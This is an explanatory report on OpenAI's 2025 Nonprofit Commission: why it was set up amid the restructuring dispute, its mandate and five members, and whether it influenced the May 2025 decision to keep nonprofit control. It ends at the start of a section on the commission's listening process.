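# The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission of 2025: formation, mandate and members

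## Why did OpenAI set up a commission on its nonprofit in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, a temporary group to advise the board of the company's nonprofit parent. Its four advisors and a convener had 90 days to recommend how the nonprofit could best use its money and OpenAI's technology for the public good. The board did not have to follow their advice.

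When OpenAI set up the commission, it was also trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control, a change that officials in two states could block. Because of this overlap, people disagreed from the start about the commission's purpose.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory incorporated in Delaware and run from California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donors gave it $137 million in cash, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024).

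By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need something like $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so they set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times their stake for the first investors, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the new company. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all of the staff backed him and he soon returned.

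On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would exchange its existing financial interest for shares. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money, because investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

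| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's own directors |
| What the nonprofit owns | A capped stake, plus the profits above everyone's caps | Ordinary shares, at a value that independent advisers set |
| What the nonprofit does | Oversees the development of AGI | Hires staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science |

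If the nonprofit's directors judged a new AI model too dangerous to release, the 2019 structure let them order the company to hold it back and replace executives who refused. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would own very valuable shares and its directors could object, but the PBC would decide. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against the plan, said in a November 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, that the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no other tie to the business. He also noted that OpenAI's list of charitable fields left out AI safety.

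### Why the Attorneys General mattered

By law, a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose and may not divert them to private gain. OpenAI's founders wrote the same rule into its certificate of incorporation, which "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its mission. Each state's Attorney General enforces the rule on the public's behalf. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025).

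The attorneys general of Delaware and California were both asking questions before OpenAI published its plan. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings began a review on 9 October 2024. On 6 December, a deputy of California's Rob Bonta wrote to OpenAI to ask how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth, according to The Markup's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). A reply was due on 8 January, and Bonta's office would not tell CalMatters (2025) whether OpenAI had replied.

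News reports generally described the plan as needing approval from both Attorneys General. Their leverage came from the power to investigate a charity's transactions and ask a court to stop them. Whitmer pointed out that they had power over OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it, so the plan would have taken away much of that power by ending the charity's control.

A harder legal question was whether control is itself a charitable asset. If it is, the nonprofit could not give it up without receiving its full value, and there was no agreed way to price the right to direct a leading AI company. Opponents of the plan wanted any valuation to include that right. OpenAI's lawyers described the charitable assets more narrowly, as principally the nonprofit's financial stakes in the for-profit arm, in a letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action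 to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025).

### The funding deadline

OpenAI had limited time to settle these questions. On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion of new funding at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led the round, and its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out the conditions. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment, in December, would be up to $30 billion if the for-profit arm had completed a "recapitalization" by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise, it would fall to $10 billion.

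Up to half of the round depended on OpenAI finishing its restructuring in about nine months. The lawyers wrote in their May letter that many potential investors had declined to take part because of OpenAI's structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes to it a condition.

SoftBank's published condition concerned how OpenAI divides its returns among investors and did not mention ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI later dropped the idea of removing that control, and SoftBank still paid in full on 26 December 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

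### Two weeks in April

On 2 April, two days after the funding news, OpenAI (2025) announced the commission in *New commission to provide insight as OpenAI builds the world's best-equipped nonprofit*. OpenAI said the board had directed it to convene experts who would help its philanthropy understand the problems that nonprofits face. It promised to name the experts within the month and said they would deliver their findings 90 days later. The board, it said, would consider those findings as it reshaped the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025".

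A week later, on Wednesday 9 April 2025, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to take OpenAI to court. That date appears at the top of the petition, San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), and in the reply from OpenAI's lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported the filing the same day.

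The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the coalition, which had about 60 members by Bloomberg Law's count. The signatories included some of the state's largest grantmakers, such as The California Endowment, the James Irvine Foundation and the California Community Foundation. Labour groups also signed, including the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, United Domestic Workers and the western council of the food workers' union UFCW.

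The petitioners accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets flow to private investors, and traced the problem back through several years:

- In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources into the for-profit arm. The petitioners accepted that this was technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board stayed in control.
- In November 2023 Altman's quick return showed, in their view, that the board could no longer use that control.
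- The December 2024 plan would remove it altogether.

They also argued that OpenAI was breaking the conditions of its federal tax exemption because private investors stood to gain so much from a charity's work.

The coalition asked Bonta to investigate, and then to sue to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets, including the right of control, and transfer those assets to charities independent of OpenAI. It proposed a minimum value of $97.4 billion, which a group of investors led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become a rival, had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February. The coalition's press release, San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, put the charitable assets at up to $300 billion. That was the valuation of the entire company, including the investors' share, so the petition's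 figure is a better guide to what the coalition was claiming.

The coalition's model was the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers and providers became for-profit companies and California regulators made them fund independent foundations. One signatory, The California Wellness Foundation, was created through one of these conversions. The coalition was mainly concerned with who would hold the charity's wealth after a conversion. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, said the coalition did not object to nonprofits becoming for-profits as such, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025).

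OpenAI's lawyers replied that the petitioners had misunderstood and that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit would lose control. Their claim was correct on 15 May, ten days after OpenAI had changed its plan, but not on 9 April, when the public plan still called for the PBC to run and control the business.

OpenAI (2025) named the members on 15 April in *OpenAI announces nonprofit commission advisors*. The advisors were the labour leader Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the former foundation president Robert K. Ross and the lawyer Jack Oliver. Daniel Zingale, who had advised California governors of both parties, was the convener. In a letter made public the same day, Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit against the restructuring (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Reuters). Bonta continued his own review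 of OpenAI.

### Guidance or persuasion?

OpenAI said it set up the commission because its nonprofit would soon have "potentially historic" resources and needed advice on using them. This explanation is largely convincing. Under the December 2024 plan the nonprofit was to become a very large grantmaker, and it had yet to hire the leadership and staff for that work. Of the eight independent directors whom OpenAI's lawyers listed in May, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run a major foundation. Most of the others had made their careers in technology, finance, law or the military. Such a board had an ordinary reason to consult people who know community organisations.

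Critics thought OpenAI was courting opinion in California. In an Associated Press story carried by Click2Houston, *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*, Orson Aguilar, who heads LatinoProsperity and had signed the petition, praised the individual advisors but called the commission "a calculated distraction from the core problem", which he saw as the misuse of charitable assets. Sharon Goldman (2025) argued in Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the timing and the famous names suggested the purpose was only partly philanthropic, because OpenAI needed Bonta's approval and the commission could help it look faithful to its mission. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* objected that critics were concerned about who would control OpenAI's most advanced systems, not how much charity it did, and that the commission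 had no bearing on who would control them.

OpenAI announced the commission, and promised to name its advisors, a week before the coalition filed its petition, so the petition cannot have been the cause. Goldman emphasized that the names came out a week after the petition, but the earlier announcement weakens this point. Pressure in general may still have been the cause, because Bonta's office had been asking questions since December and the petitioners had raised their concerns with him before April. The year-end date is also ambiguous. It closely matches SoftBank's deadline, but a charity that expects a huge block of shares by December also needs to know by then what to do with them.

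The emphasis on California is harder to explain by philanthropy alone. OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity, but both announcements emphasized its home state, and four of the five people it chose had become known for their work there. Ross and Zingale had both worked at The California Endowment, which had signed the petition six days before OpenAI appointed them. Companies do often give where they are based. And if OpenAI had been concerned only with regulators, it might also have mentioned Delaware, whose Attorney General had comparable power over the plan, but neither announcement did. The pattern fits an effort to gain support among California's nonprofits better than one aimed narrowly at the two officials.

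Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs, including its dealings with governments, promoted the commission in a LinkedIn post that Goldman quoted. He wrote that the philanthropy would grow "as our affiliated company grows in value" and would put AI tools in the hands of nonprofits across California and beyond. The nonprofit still controlled the company, so the word "affiliated" suggests that Lehane already pictured the charity as the December 2024 plan had described it, as a grantmaker alongside the business. His involvement also shows that OpenAI's political staff saw value in publicising the commission, though a public affairs chief would promote a sincere philanthropic project too.

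The most direct evidence is the May letter to Bonta from OpenAI's lawyers. In it, they said that OpenAI had increased its contact with nonprofits and created the commission to further its mission, "especially in the face of such detractors", meaning Musk and other powerful critics. They described each member's record, said the commission would help OpenAI's technology benefit "the citizens of California and beyond", and added that every petitioner had been asked for input. OpenAI was therefore using the commission to argue its case to the official reviewing its plan. But the lawyers were answering a petition six weeks after the first announcement, and would have cited anything that helped. Their letter is good evidence of how OpenAI used the commission by May, but much weaker evidence of why the board ordered the company to create it.

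## What was the commission asked to do, and who sat on it?

OpenAI announced the commission on 2 April 2025 and named its members on 15 April. Both times it asked for advice on philanthropy, not on the restructuring that its critics were fighting. The five people it chose had strong records in California's foundations, unions, health agencies and politics, but OpenAI's biographies of them list no work in AI research, AI safety or charity law.

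### The mandate

On 2 April OpenAI wanted experts to explain the problems nonprofits face, but by 15 April it mainly wanted the group to collect other people's views.

| | 2 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help OpenAI's philanthropy understand "the most urgent and intractable problems nonprofits face" | Gather views on how the philanthropy can address "long-term systemic issues" |
| Members | "A select group of experts" | Four "advisors" and a convener |
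| People to consult | Leaders and communities in health, science, education and public services | People in the same four fields, plus "impacted communities and everyday people" |
| Risks of AI | No mention | "Both the promise and risks of AI" |
| Time allowed | 90 days | 90 days |

The 15 April announcement set the advisors three tasks:

- Advise the board on how to guide an open process of community engagement, with ordinary people taking part alongside the leaders of nonprofits and foundations.
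- Bring together the best ideas from people and organisations in health, science, education and public services, including in California.
- Submit findings to the board within 90 days.

The change from an expert panel to a consultation meant that members needed the trust of the groups they consulted as well as expertise. OpenAI called the findings "a key milestone" in a continuing process, so it seems to have expected some consultation to continue after the commission finished.

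OpenAI did not say when the 90 days began. If they began when the advisors were named, they ended on 14 July, two days before the date on the members' report, 16 July. In that time, the members had to plan a consultation, hold it and write up the results.

### Limits on the commission's role

OpenAI chose the members of this temporary body and kept the decisions for itself. Its board promised only to "consider" their insights. The board did not commit to explaining which advice it rejected or to publishing the findings, though it later published them. Neither announcement mentions a budget, a staff or a right to see OpenAI's documents. The commission's report credits Calvin Kia Abbasi as principal writer and Serena Kirk with community liaison, so the commission had some help by the end.

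In a July statement on that report, OpenAI's board called the commission "independent" and noted that OpenAI had convened it. Both can be true, because a company can choose its advisers and then not interfere with their work, though the choice itself influences the advice.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, may have brought in Daniel Zingale as the commission's convener. The claim comes from *Sam Altman Quietly Taps Top Democrat Operatives To Help ChatGPT Plot For-Profit* (2025), a hostile summary of a Politico article. This is weak, second-hand evidence, though it fits with Lehane's public promotion of the commission.

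The mandate also left out the questions that OpenAI's critics cared about most. OpenAI did not ask the commission who should control the business, what the charitable assets were worth or how to make AI safe. The closest the mandate came to mentioning safety was the phrase "both the promise and risks of AI", which in context describes what the advisors should bear in mind while thinking about philanthropy. It would cover a grant to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, for example, but it is a stretch to read it as a request to judge whether OpenAI's models are safe.

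Goldman thought the mandate marked "the end of an era" for the nonprofit. OpenAI had created the charity to develop AGI safely, she wrote, and the commission sounded more like a way to share OpenAI's technology so that other nonprofits could work more efficiently. She wondered whether those nonprofits would end up buying OpenAI's own products.

There were ordinary reasons to leave out control and valuation. The board and two Attorneys General were already dealing with both, and pricing the charity's rights is work for bankers and lawyers. But without a valuation the members had to advise on spending an unknown sum, and a charity with more than a hundred billion dollars needs a very different plan from one with a few hundred million. The nonprofit had reported only $23 million in assets for 2023, according to a July Associated Press story in Newsday, and OpenAI gave no figure for what it would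 receive. By the end of 2025 its stake in the business was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The omission of safety is harder to defend. Charities can fund independent AI safety research just as they fund clinics or schools, so OpenAI could have added it to health, science, education and public services without reopening the question of control.

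The members took a broader view of their job. Their report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, 2025), notes that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, affirms a duty to humanity and promises to spread AI's benefits widely. The members wrote that their charge was "to translate those commitments into institutional form", so they advised on the nonprofit's governance as well as its grants.

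The 2 April announcement gave them some support for this. OpenAI wrote there that "an important part of the commission's task" was ensuring that its innovation works for people, "not the other way around", and that the board would use the commission's insights as it worked to "evolve" the nonprofit. Neither statement mentions control, but both are broad enough to cover advice on how OpenAI should run its charity. The 15 April list of tasks was narrower and did not repeat them.

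### The five members

OpenAI's 15 April announcement is the main source on the members' careers. Press reports confirm its main points and add several facts OpenAI left out.

Dolores Huerta was the best known of the five. She and Cesar Chavez founded the United Farm Workers, a union for farm labourers, in 1962. In 2002 she started the Dolores Huerta Foundation, which trains community organisers in California. Her honours include the Presidential Medal of Freedom. She had spent decades organising people with little money or political influence, and OpenAI said it wanted to hear from such people, among others. She had turned 95 the week before her appointment. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that she had not commented publicly on the appointment. The site doubted that OpenAI would listen to a lifelong advocate for low-wage farmworkers.

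Monica Lozano had been publisher and editor of La Opinión, the Spanish-language newspaper her grandfather founded, and chief executive of the media company ImpreMedia. OpenAI wrote that she had also chaired the State Board of Education, the University of California's Board of Regents and the Weingart Foundation. Her most recent post was president of the College Futures Foundation, which works to get more low-income students and students of colour into college. Goldman described her as still holding that post, but OpenAI referred to it in the past tense. OpenAI also wrote that she sat on the boards of "important for-profit companies" without naming them. Goldman reported that one was Apple. Lozano therefore had a director's duties to one large technology company while she advised the charity that controlled another, and OpenAI should have told readers this.

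Robert K. Ross, a doctor by training, had run The California Endowment, a statewide health foundation, for more than two decades. He had recently retired, according to an April Associated Press story in Click2Houston. OpenAI said he had also held senior public health posts in California and advised two US presidents. He had long experience of giving away a large endowment, which the OpenAI nonprofit was about to do. The California Endowment also had a similar origin. It was created in 1996, when Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved its business into a for-profit company. The April petitioners held up this kind of conversion as a model.

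Jack Oliver was the only member whose career was mainly outside California. OpenAI called him "a leader in government, technology, business and advocacy", while the Associated Press called him a longtime Republican campaign fundraiser. OpenAI did not mention the fundraising, but it did list his seat on an advisory council for George W. Bush's presidential library. He had also co-chaired the ONE Campaign, the singer Bono's group against poverty and disease, and was involved with the Robin Hood Foundation.

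OpenAI also disclosed more business ties for Oliver than for any other member. He was a managing partner at Finback Partners and had spent 11 years as a senior adviser at the bank Barclays. OpenAI listed him as an attorney at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), but the firm described him in *OpenAI Nonprofit Commission Appointment Underscores Depth of BCLP's AI Offering* (BCLP, 2025) as a senior policy advisor who led its public policy and government affairs team. As the title suggests, the firm used his appointment to advertise its AI practice to clients. Two other lawyers led that practice, so the advertisement is not good evidence that Oliver was an expert on AI.

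Daniel Zingale, the commission's convener, had spent much of his career in and around state government. He had led the Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, and served on the Agricultural Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between farm employers and unions. OpenAI also called him a pioneering voice for people living with HIV. According to the Associated Press, he had advised three governors, including Democrat Gavin Newsom and Republican Arnold Schwarzenegger.

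OpenAI disclosed that Zingale still sat on California's Delta Stewardship Council and worked part-time as a strategic adviser to Sacramento Advocates, a lobbying firm. His contacts would have helped him arrange meetings across the state. They were also valuable to OpenAI, which needed state officials to listen to it.

Several members had connections with one another. Zingale had been a senior vice president at The California Endowment, probably under Ross, given how long Ross ran it. Zingale's time on the farm labour board had also brought him into the field where Huerta's union worked. People who already know each other can start quickly, which helps when they have only 90 days, but they are also likely to know the same organisations.

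The commission's list of groups that gave it input includes the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the United Farm Workers, College Futures and The California Endowment. These were natural choices for a consultation of California nonprofits, but the commission was advising on a future source of grants that groups like Huerta's foundation could apply for. Foundations usually handle such conflicts by having advisers declare their interests. OpenAI mentioned no such rule in either announcement.

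### Pay

The public record doesn't make clear whether OpenAI paid the members. SFist noted in April 2025 that nobody had said whether the roles were paid, and neither the commission's report nor the board's July statement clarified this. The summary of Politico's reporting described Zingale as "not an official employee", which could describe either an unpaid volunteer or a paid consultant.

The New York Times obtained the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025. The passages that Slashdot quoted cover the nonprofit's assets and about $41 million in grants, but not the commission. Even the full filing might not show whether the commission's members were paid. US charities have to name their highest-paid outside contractors only above $100,000, so smaller fees need not appear. The board had also told the company to convene the commission, and if the company paid the members, the filing would not list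 the money as a payment by the charity.

OpenAI called the commission independent, and it could have supported that description by stating who paid for the members' time, travel and two helpers. Fees for this kind of work are common and would not discredit the advice.

### How well the group suited the task

The choice of members was sensible for the job OpenAI described on 15 April. Ross and Lozano had both led foundations, so they knew how grant programmes succeed and fail. Huerta could bring in farmworkers and local organisers who might have ignored an invitation from a technology company. Zingale knew the state's agencies. Oliver gave a mostly Californian group some standing with Republicans, and he was the only member whose biography included work on global poverty.

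OpenAI's board also had some of the expertise that the commission lacked. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) profiles several of its directors. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, specialises in AI safety and chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Nicole Seligman is a litigator who was general counsel of Sony. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, had led the development of cancer drugs. With these members, the board needed outside scientists and lawyers less than it needed people who knew community groups.

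This defence is more convincing on grants than on the risks of AI. Kolter and Seligman belonged to the board that was considering the restructuring, so they could not give it an outside opinion. The commission's list of contributors does include specialists, such as the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the technology's progress. But experts on AI risk disagree sharply, and a panel with no background in the field would have found it hard to judge between them in three months.

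The lack of a charity lawyer also mattered, because how much the nonprofit could spend and how far it could act independently of the company depended on legal questions that were still open in April. Ross had seen how one conversion settled such questions when he ran The California Endowment, but running a foundation after a conversion is different from negotiating the conversion's terms.

The commission was also weak in science, one of the four fields OpenAI had listed. On 15 April, OpenAI wrote about using AI for discoveries and drug development. Ross had a medical degree, but his career was in public health and grantmaking, and no biography mentions laboratory research or funding for it. By June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, the nonprofit had set aside $25 billion for curing disease and for "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of advanced AI. The commission's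 own members had the least expertise in these two fields.

OpenAI could have filled most of these gaps by adding a charity lawyer, a safety researcher and a research scientist to the five-member panel. It did not, which suggests it wanted help with listening to communities and giving money away, as the 15 April announcement described.

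## Did the commission influence the May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control?

The commission probably did not influence the decision. On 5 May 2025, 20 days after OpenAI named the commission's members, its board announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. OpenAI credited unnamed "civic leaders" and talks with the Attorneys General of California and Delaware. No commission member or OpenAI director, and neither Attorney General, is known to have publicly credited the commission.

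### What the board decided

OpenAI (2025) announced the decision in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, which contains a short statement by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, and a letter from Sam Altman to employees. The board reversed the most disputed part of the December 2024 plan and kept most of the rest.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The PBC's own directors | The nonprofit |
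| Legal form of the business | PBC | PBC |
| Caps on investors' returns | Removed | Removed |
| What the nonprofit owns | Shares, at a value that independent advisers set | Shares, in an amount that independent advisers support |

Removing the caps affected the nonprofit as well as the investors, because it would exchange its claim to all profits above the caps for ordinary shares. It could sell the shares much sooner, but they would bring it only part of any very large profits later. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI company seemed likely to dominate, but not with many competitors.

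The board did not say how many shares the nonprofit would get. Taylor declined to give a figure on a call with reporters, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025). Four months later, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), Taylor put the stake's value at more than $100 billion.

The announcement also did not define "control". Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the same people as the nonprofit's board at first. In their 15 May letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers added that the nonprofit could remove those directors at any time and for any reason, and that major decisions, such as a sale of the company or a change to its mission, would need the nonprofit's consent.

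Even so, the new plan protected the mission less strictly than the 2019 structure in one respect. OpenAI had told its earlier investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would pick the company's directors, but as directors of a PBC they would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. In October the Attorneys General removed that requirement for decisions about safety and security.

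Neither Attorney General had approved the plan by 5 May, although The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported that both had. California's office told the Associated Press that its review "remains an ongoing matter", and Delaware's did not issue its statement of no objection until 28 October.

### Whom OpenAI credited

Taylor wrote that the board decided "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two Attorneys General's offices, and Altman used almost the same words. Taylor did not mention the commission, while Altman mentioned it twice, both times when discussing future work. He looked forward to working out the details of the plan with "them, Microsoft, and our newly appointed nonprofit commissioners", and he expected to "soon get recommendations" on how the nonprofit's work could help in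 health, education, public services and science.

The commission's advice is very unlikely to have caused the decision. By 5 May its members had served 20 of their 90 days and had not submitted their findings. OpenAI had also never asked them who should control the business. Ten days later, the lawyers still described a request for input from nonprofits as one of the commission's "first steps", and that request concerned the same four charitable fields.

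OpenAI also had good reason to credit the commission if it had influenced the decision. Saying that Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross had persuaded the board to keep nonprofit control would have impressed Bonta and answered the critics who called the commission a distraction. Taylor, Altman and the lawyers all had the opportunity to credit the commission, but none of them did.

Individual members might still have been among the "civic leaders". Huerta and Ross fit the description, and OpenAI presumably talked to all five members while recruiting them. Ross and Daniel Zingale could also have passed on the objections of their former employer, The California Endowment, which had signed the April petition. Altman mentioned the commissioners separately, but a member could have given an opinion in April and also joined the later discussions. This shows only that members had an opportunity to influence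 the decision, and there is no report that any of them discussed it with OpenAI beforehand.

The wording of the lawyers' 15 May letter counts against the idea that Taylor meant the commission when he referred to "civic leaders". The letter described the commission as a group of "respected leaders" who would "learn from civic leaders", and it called the petitioners "the civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition". In these passages, the civic leaders are people outside the commission, including critics of OpenAI. The lawyers may have used the phrase somewhat differently from Taylor, but their letter is the best available evidence of whom he meant.

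### The pressure on the board

The Attorneys General had the most power over the plan. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, had focused on keeping the nonprofit in control since her review began in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her review began six months before the commission existed. Her office wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

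This is the strongest evidence about what caused the decision. But Jennings's office was describing its own success and did not explain how she prompted it, so it is unclear whether she threatened to sue. OpenAI also had reason to flatter two officials whose approval it still needed. Still, the company and the regulator gave similar accounts almost six months apart, and the timing of events is consistent with both.

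OpenAI faced similar pressure from other critics. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years according to KTVU's *Live updates*, was suing the company and Altman for betraying its charitable purpose. O'Brien and Beaty reported that a federal judge dismissed some of his claims in the week before the announcement and allowed others to go to trial in 2026.

On 11 April, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in Musk's case, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. The former employees argued that taking away the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). The judge refused the brief because it made factual claims and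 did not help her with the legal questions at that stage, according to her order, which is quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*.

In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers quoted the former employees' brief, which called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard". The employees had written it to stop OpenAI from abandoning nonprofit control, but the lawyers quoted it to praise the company for keeping that control.

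Later in April, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter to both Attorneys General, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). The signatories included experts in law, corporate governance and AI (Not for Private Gain, 2025). They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building it. They objected to moving control over AGI from a charity to a for-profit company, however much money the charity received in return.

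None of these critics could have stopped the restructuring quickly on their own. OpenAI needed to finish by the end of 2025, but Musk's trial was due after that, and the judge had turned the former employees away. The Attorneys General could go to court much sooner. The critics' best chance of influencing the board was therefore to persuade the two Attorneys General or make it politically harder for them to accept the December 2024 plan.

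Keeping nonprofit control also helped OpenAI avoid a dispute over what that control was worth. On 15 May its lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners wanted a valuation "premised on a change of control that will not occur". They dismissed Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets as irrelevant for the same reason.

The concession seems to have done little harm to OpenAI's fundraising. Altman told reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was good enough for investors. Within two days, he said SoftBank still intended to invest up to $30 billion, according to an update by The Decoder. The board could therefore give the Attorneys General much of what they wanted on control and still expect the investment. This is an inference about the board's motives, but it explains the decision without any influence from the commission.

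### What the directors said in court

Reports of the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit contain little testimony about the board's reasons for keeping nonprofit control. Taylor testified about two related matters, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. He said the board had rejected Musk's February 2025 bid because it did not want one person to control the mission. He also said the recapitalization had allowed the nonprofit to do more, because it could now sell shares to pay for its work.

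Neither answer explains the May 2025 decision. The board rejected Musk's bid while it still planned to end the nonprofit's control, so its objection to Musk cannot be what changed its mind. The nonprofit would also have received shares under the December 2024 plan, so the shares don't explain the decision either. Lopatto's posts and KTVU's daily log record no testimony from Taylor or Altman about why the board changed its plan.

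Part of the reason may be that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told Musk's lawyers not to go into detail about the recapitalization. One of their experts, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, still testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in it, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. His complaint was about money, not control of the company.

The decision helped OpenAI's lawyers at the trial. In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy told the jury that the nonprofit "still controls the for-profit", which she could not have said if the board had carried out its original plan. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Because the outcome depended on when Musk sued, it is not evidence of the board's reasons in 2025. Musk said he would appeal.

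### The petitioners' claim

Some of the petitioners have claimed credit for California's involvement. Orson Aguilar, whose organisation helped lead the April petition, did so in a July 2026 Fortune opinion piece with Catherine Bracy, head of the advocacy group TechEquity. Its headline, which an editor may have written, begins "We got California to intervene" (Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Aguilar and Bracy both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

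The claim that the petition started Bonta's investigation is doubtful if taken literally. His office wrote to OpenAI in December 2024, four months before the petition. In October 2025 Bonta said his investigation had lasted "the last year and a half" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), which would put its start in the spring of 2024. Coalition members had contacted him before they filed the petition, so they may have influenced him earlier, but there is no clear evidence that they prompted his investigation.

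It is easier to believe that the petitioners made it harder for Bonta to accept the December 2024 plan and for OpenAI to defend it. OpenAI took them seriously enough to send Bonta a 13-page reply, and the commission asked each of them for input. If Taylor used "civic leaders" as the lawyers did, he may have been crediting the petitioners.

But the petitioners most wanted the charitable assets moved to organisations independent of OpenAI, and the lawyers rejected that demand on 15 May. The board's decision was closer to the requests made in the open letter and by the former employees, and to what Jennings had been seeking since 2024.

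### What the decision meant for the commission

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would mainly have given money away, so a commission on philanthropy could have advised it on most of its work. After the 5 May decision, the nonprofit was also going to choose the directors of one of the world's most valuable private companies. OpenAI did not expand the commission's task to cover this role, and on 15 May its lawyers still described the commission's job as guiding the nonprofit's "charitable activities". Altman had suggested a larger role when he wrote of working out the new plan's details with the commissioners, but there is no evidence that the board consulted them on those details.

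The charity's two roles could also conflict. Altman wrote that the nonprofit's resources would grow as the PBC grew. If the nonprofit ordered the company to hold back a profitable but dangerous model, it could reduce the value of its own shares and the money it had for grants. With the same people on both boards, nobody independent of the company would make that choice. Advice on grants now depended partly on who governed the charity, which the members addressed in their July report.

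The commission also had to plan without knowing whether the nonprofit could sell shares to pay for grants and still keep control. The structure OpenAI later adopted allows this. Aguilar and Bracy explain that the nonprofit controls the board through a special Class N share, separate from its 26% stake in the company, so it could sell the entire stake without losing control. OpenAI had not announced this arrangement by 5 May 2025, when the commission had about 70 days left to finish its work.

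## What did the commission do, and what came of its advice?

The commission spent three months listening to people, mostly in California, and gave OpenAI's board ten recommendations in July 2025. The board thanked the members without saying which recommendations it accepted. The grants that OpenAI's nonprofit has since made to community groups resemble what the commission wanted, but they are a very small part of the spending the nonprofit has promised. Some of the commission's governance ideas also became binding on OpenAI, but through a settlement that the Attorneys General negotiated.

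### The listening process

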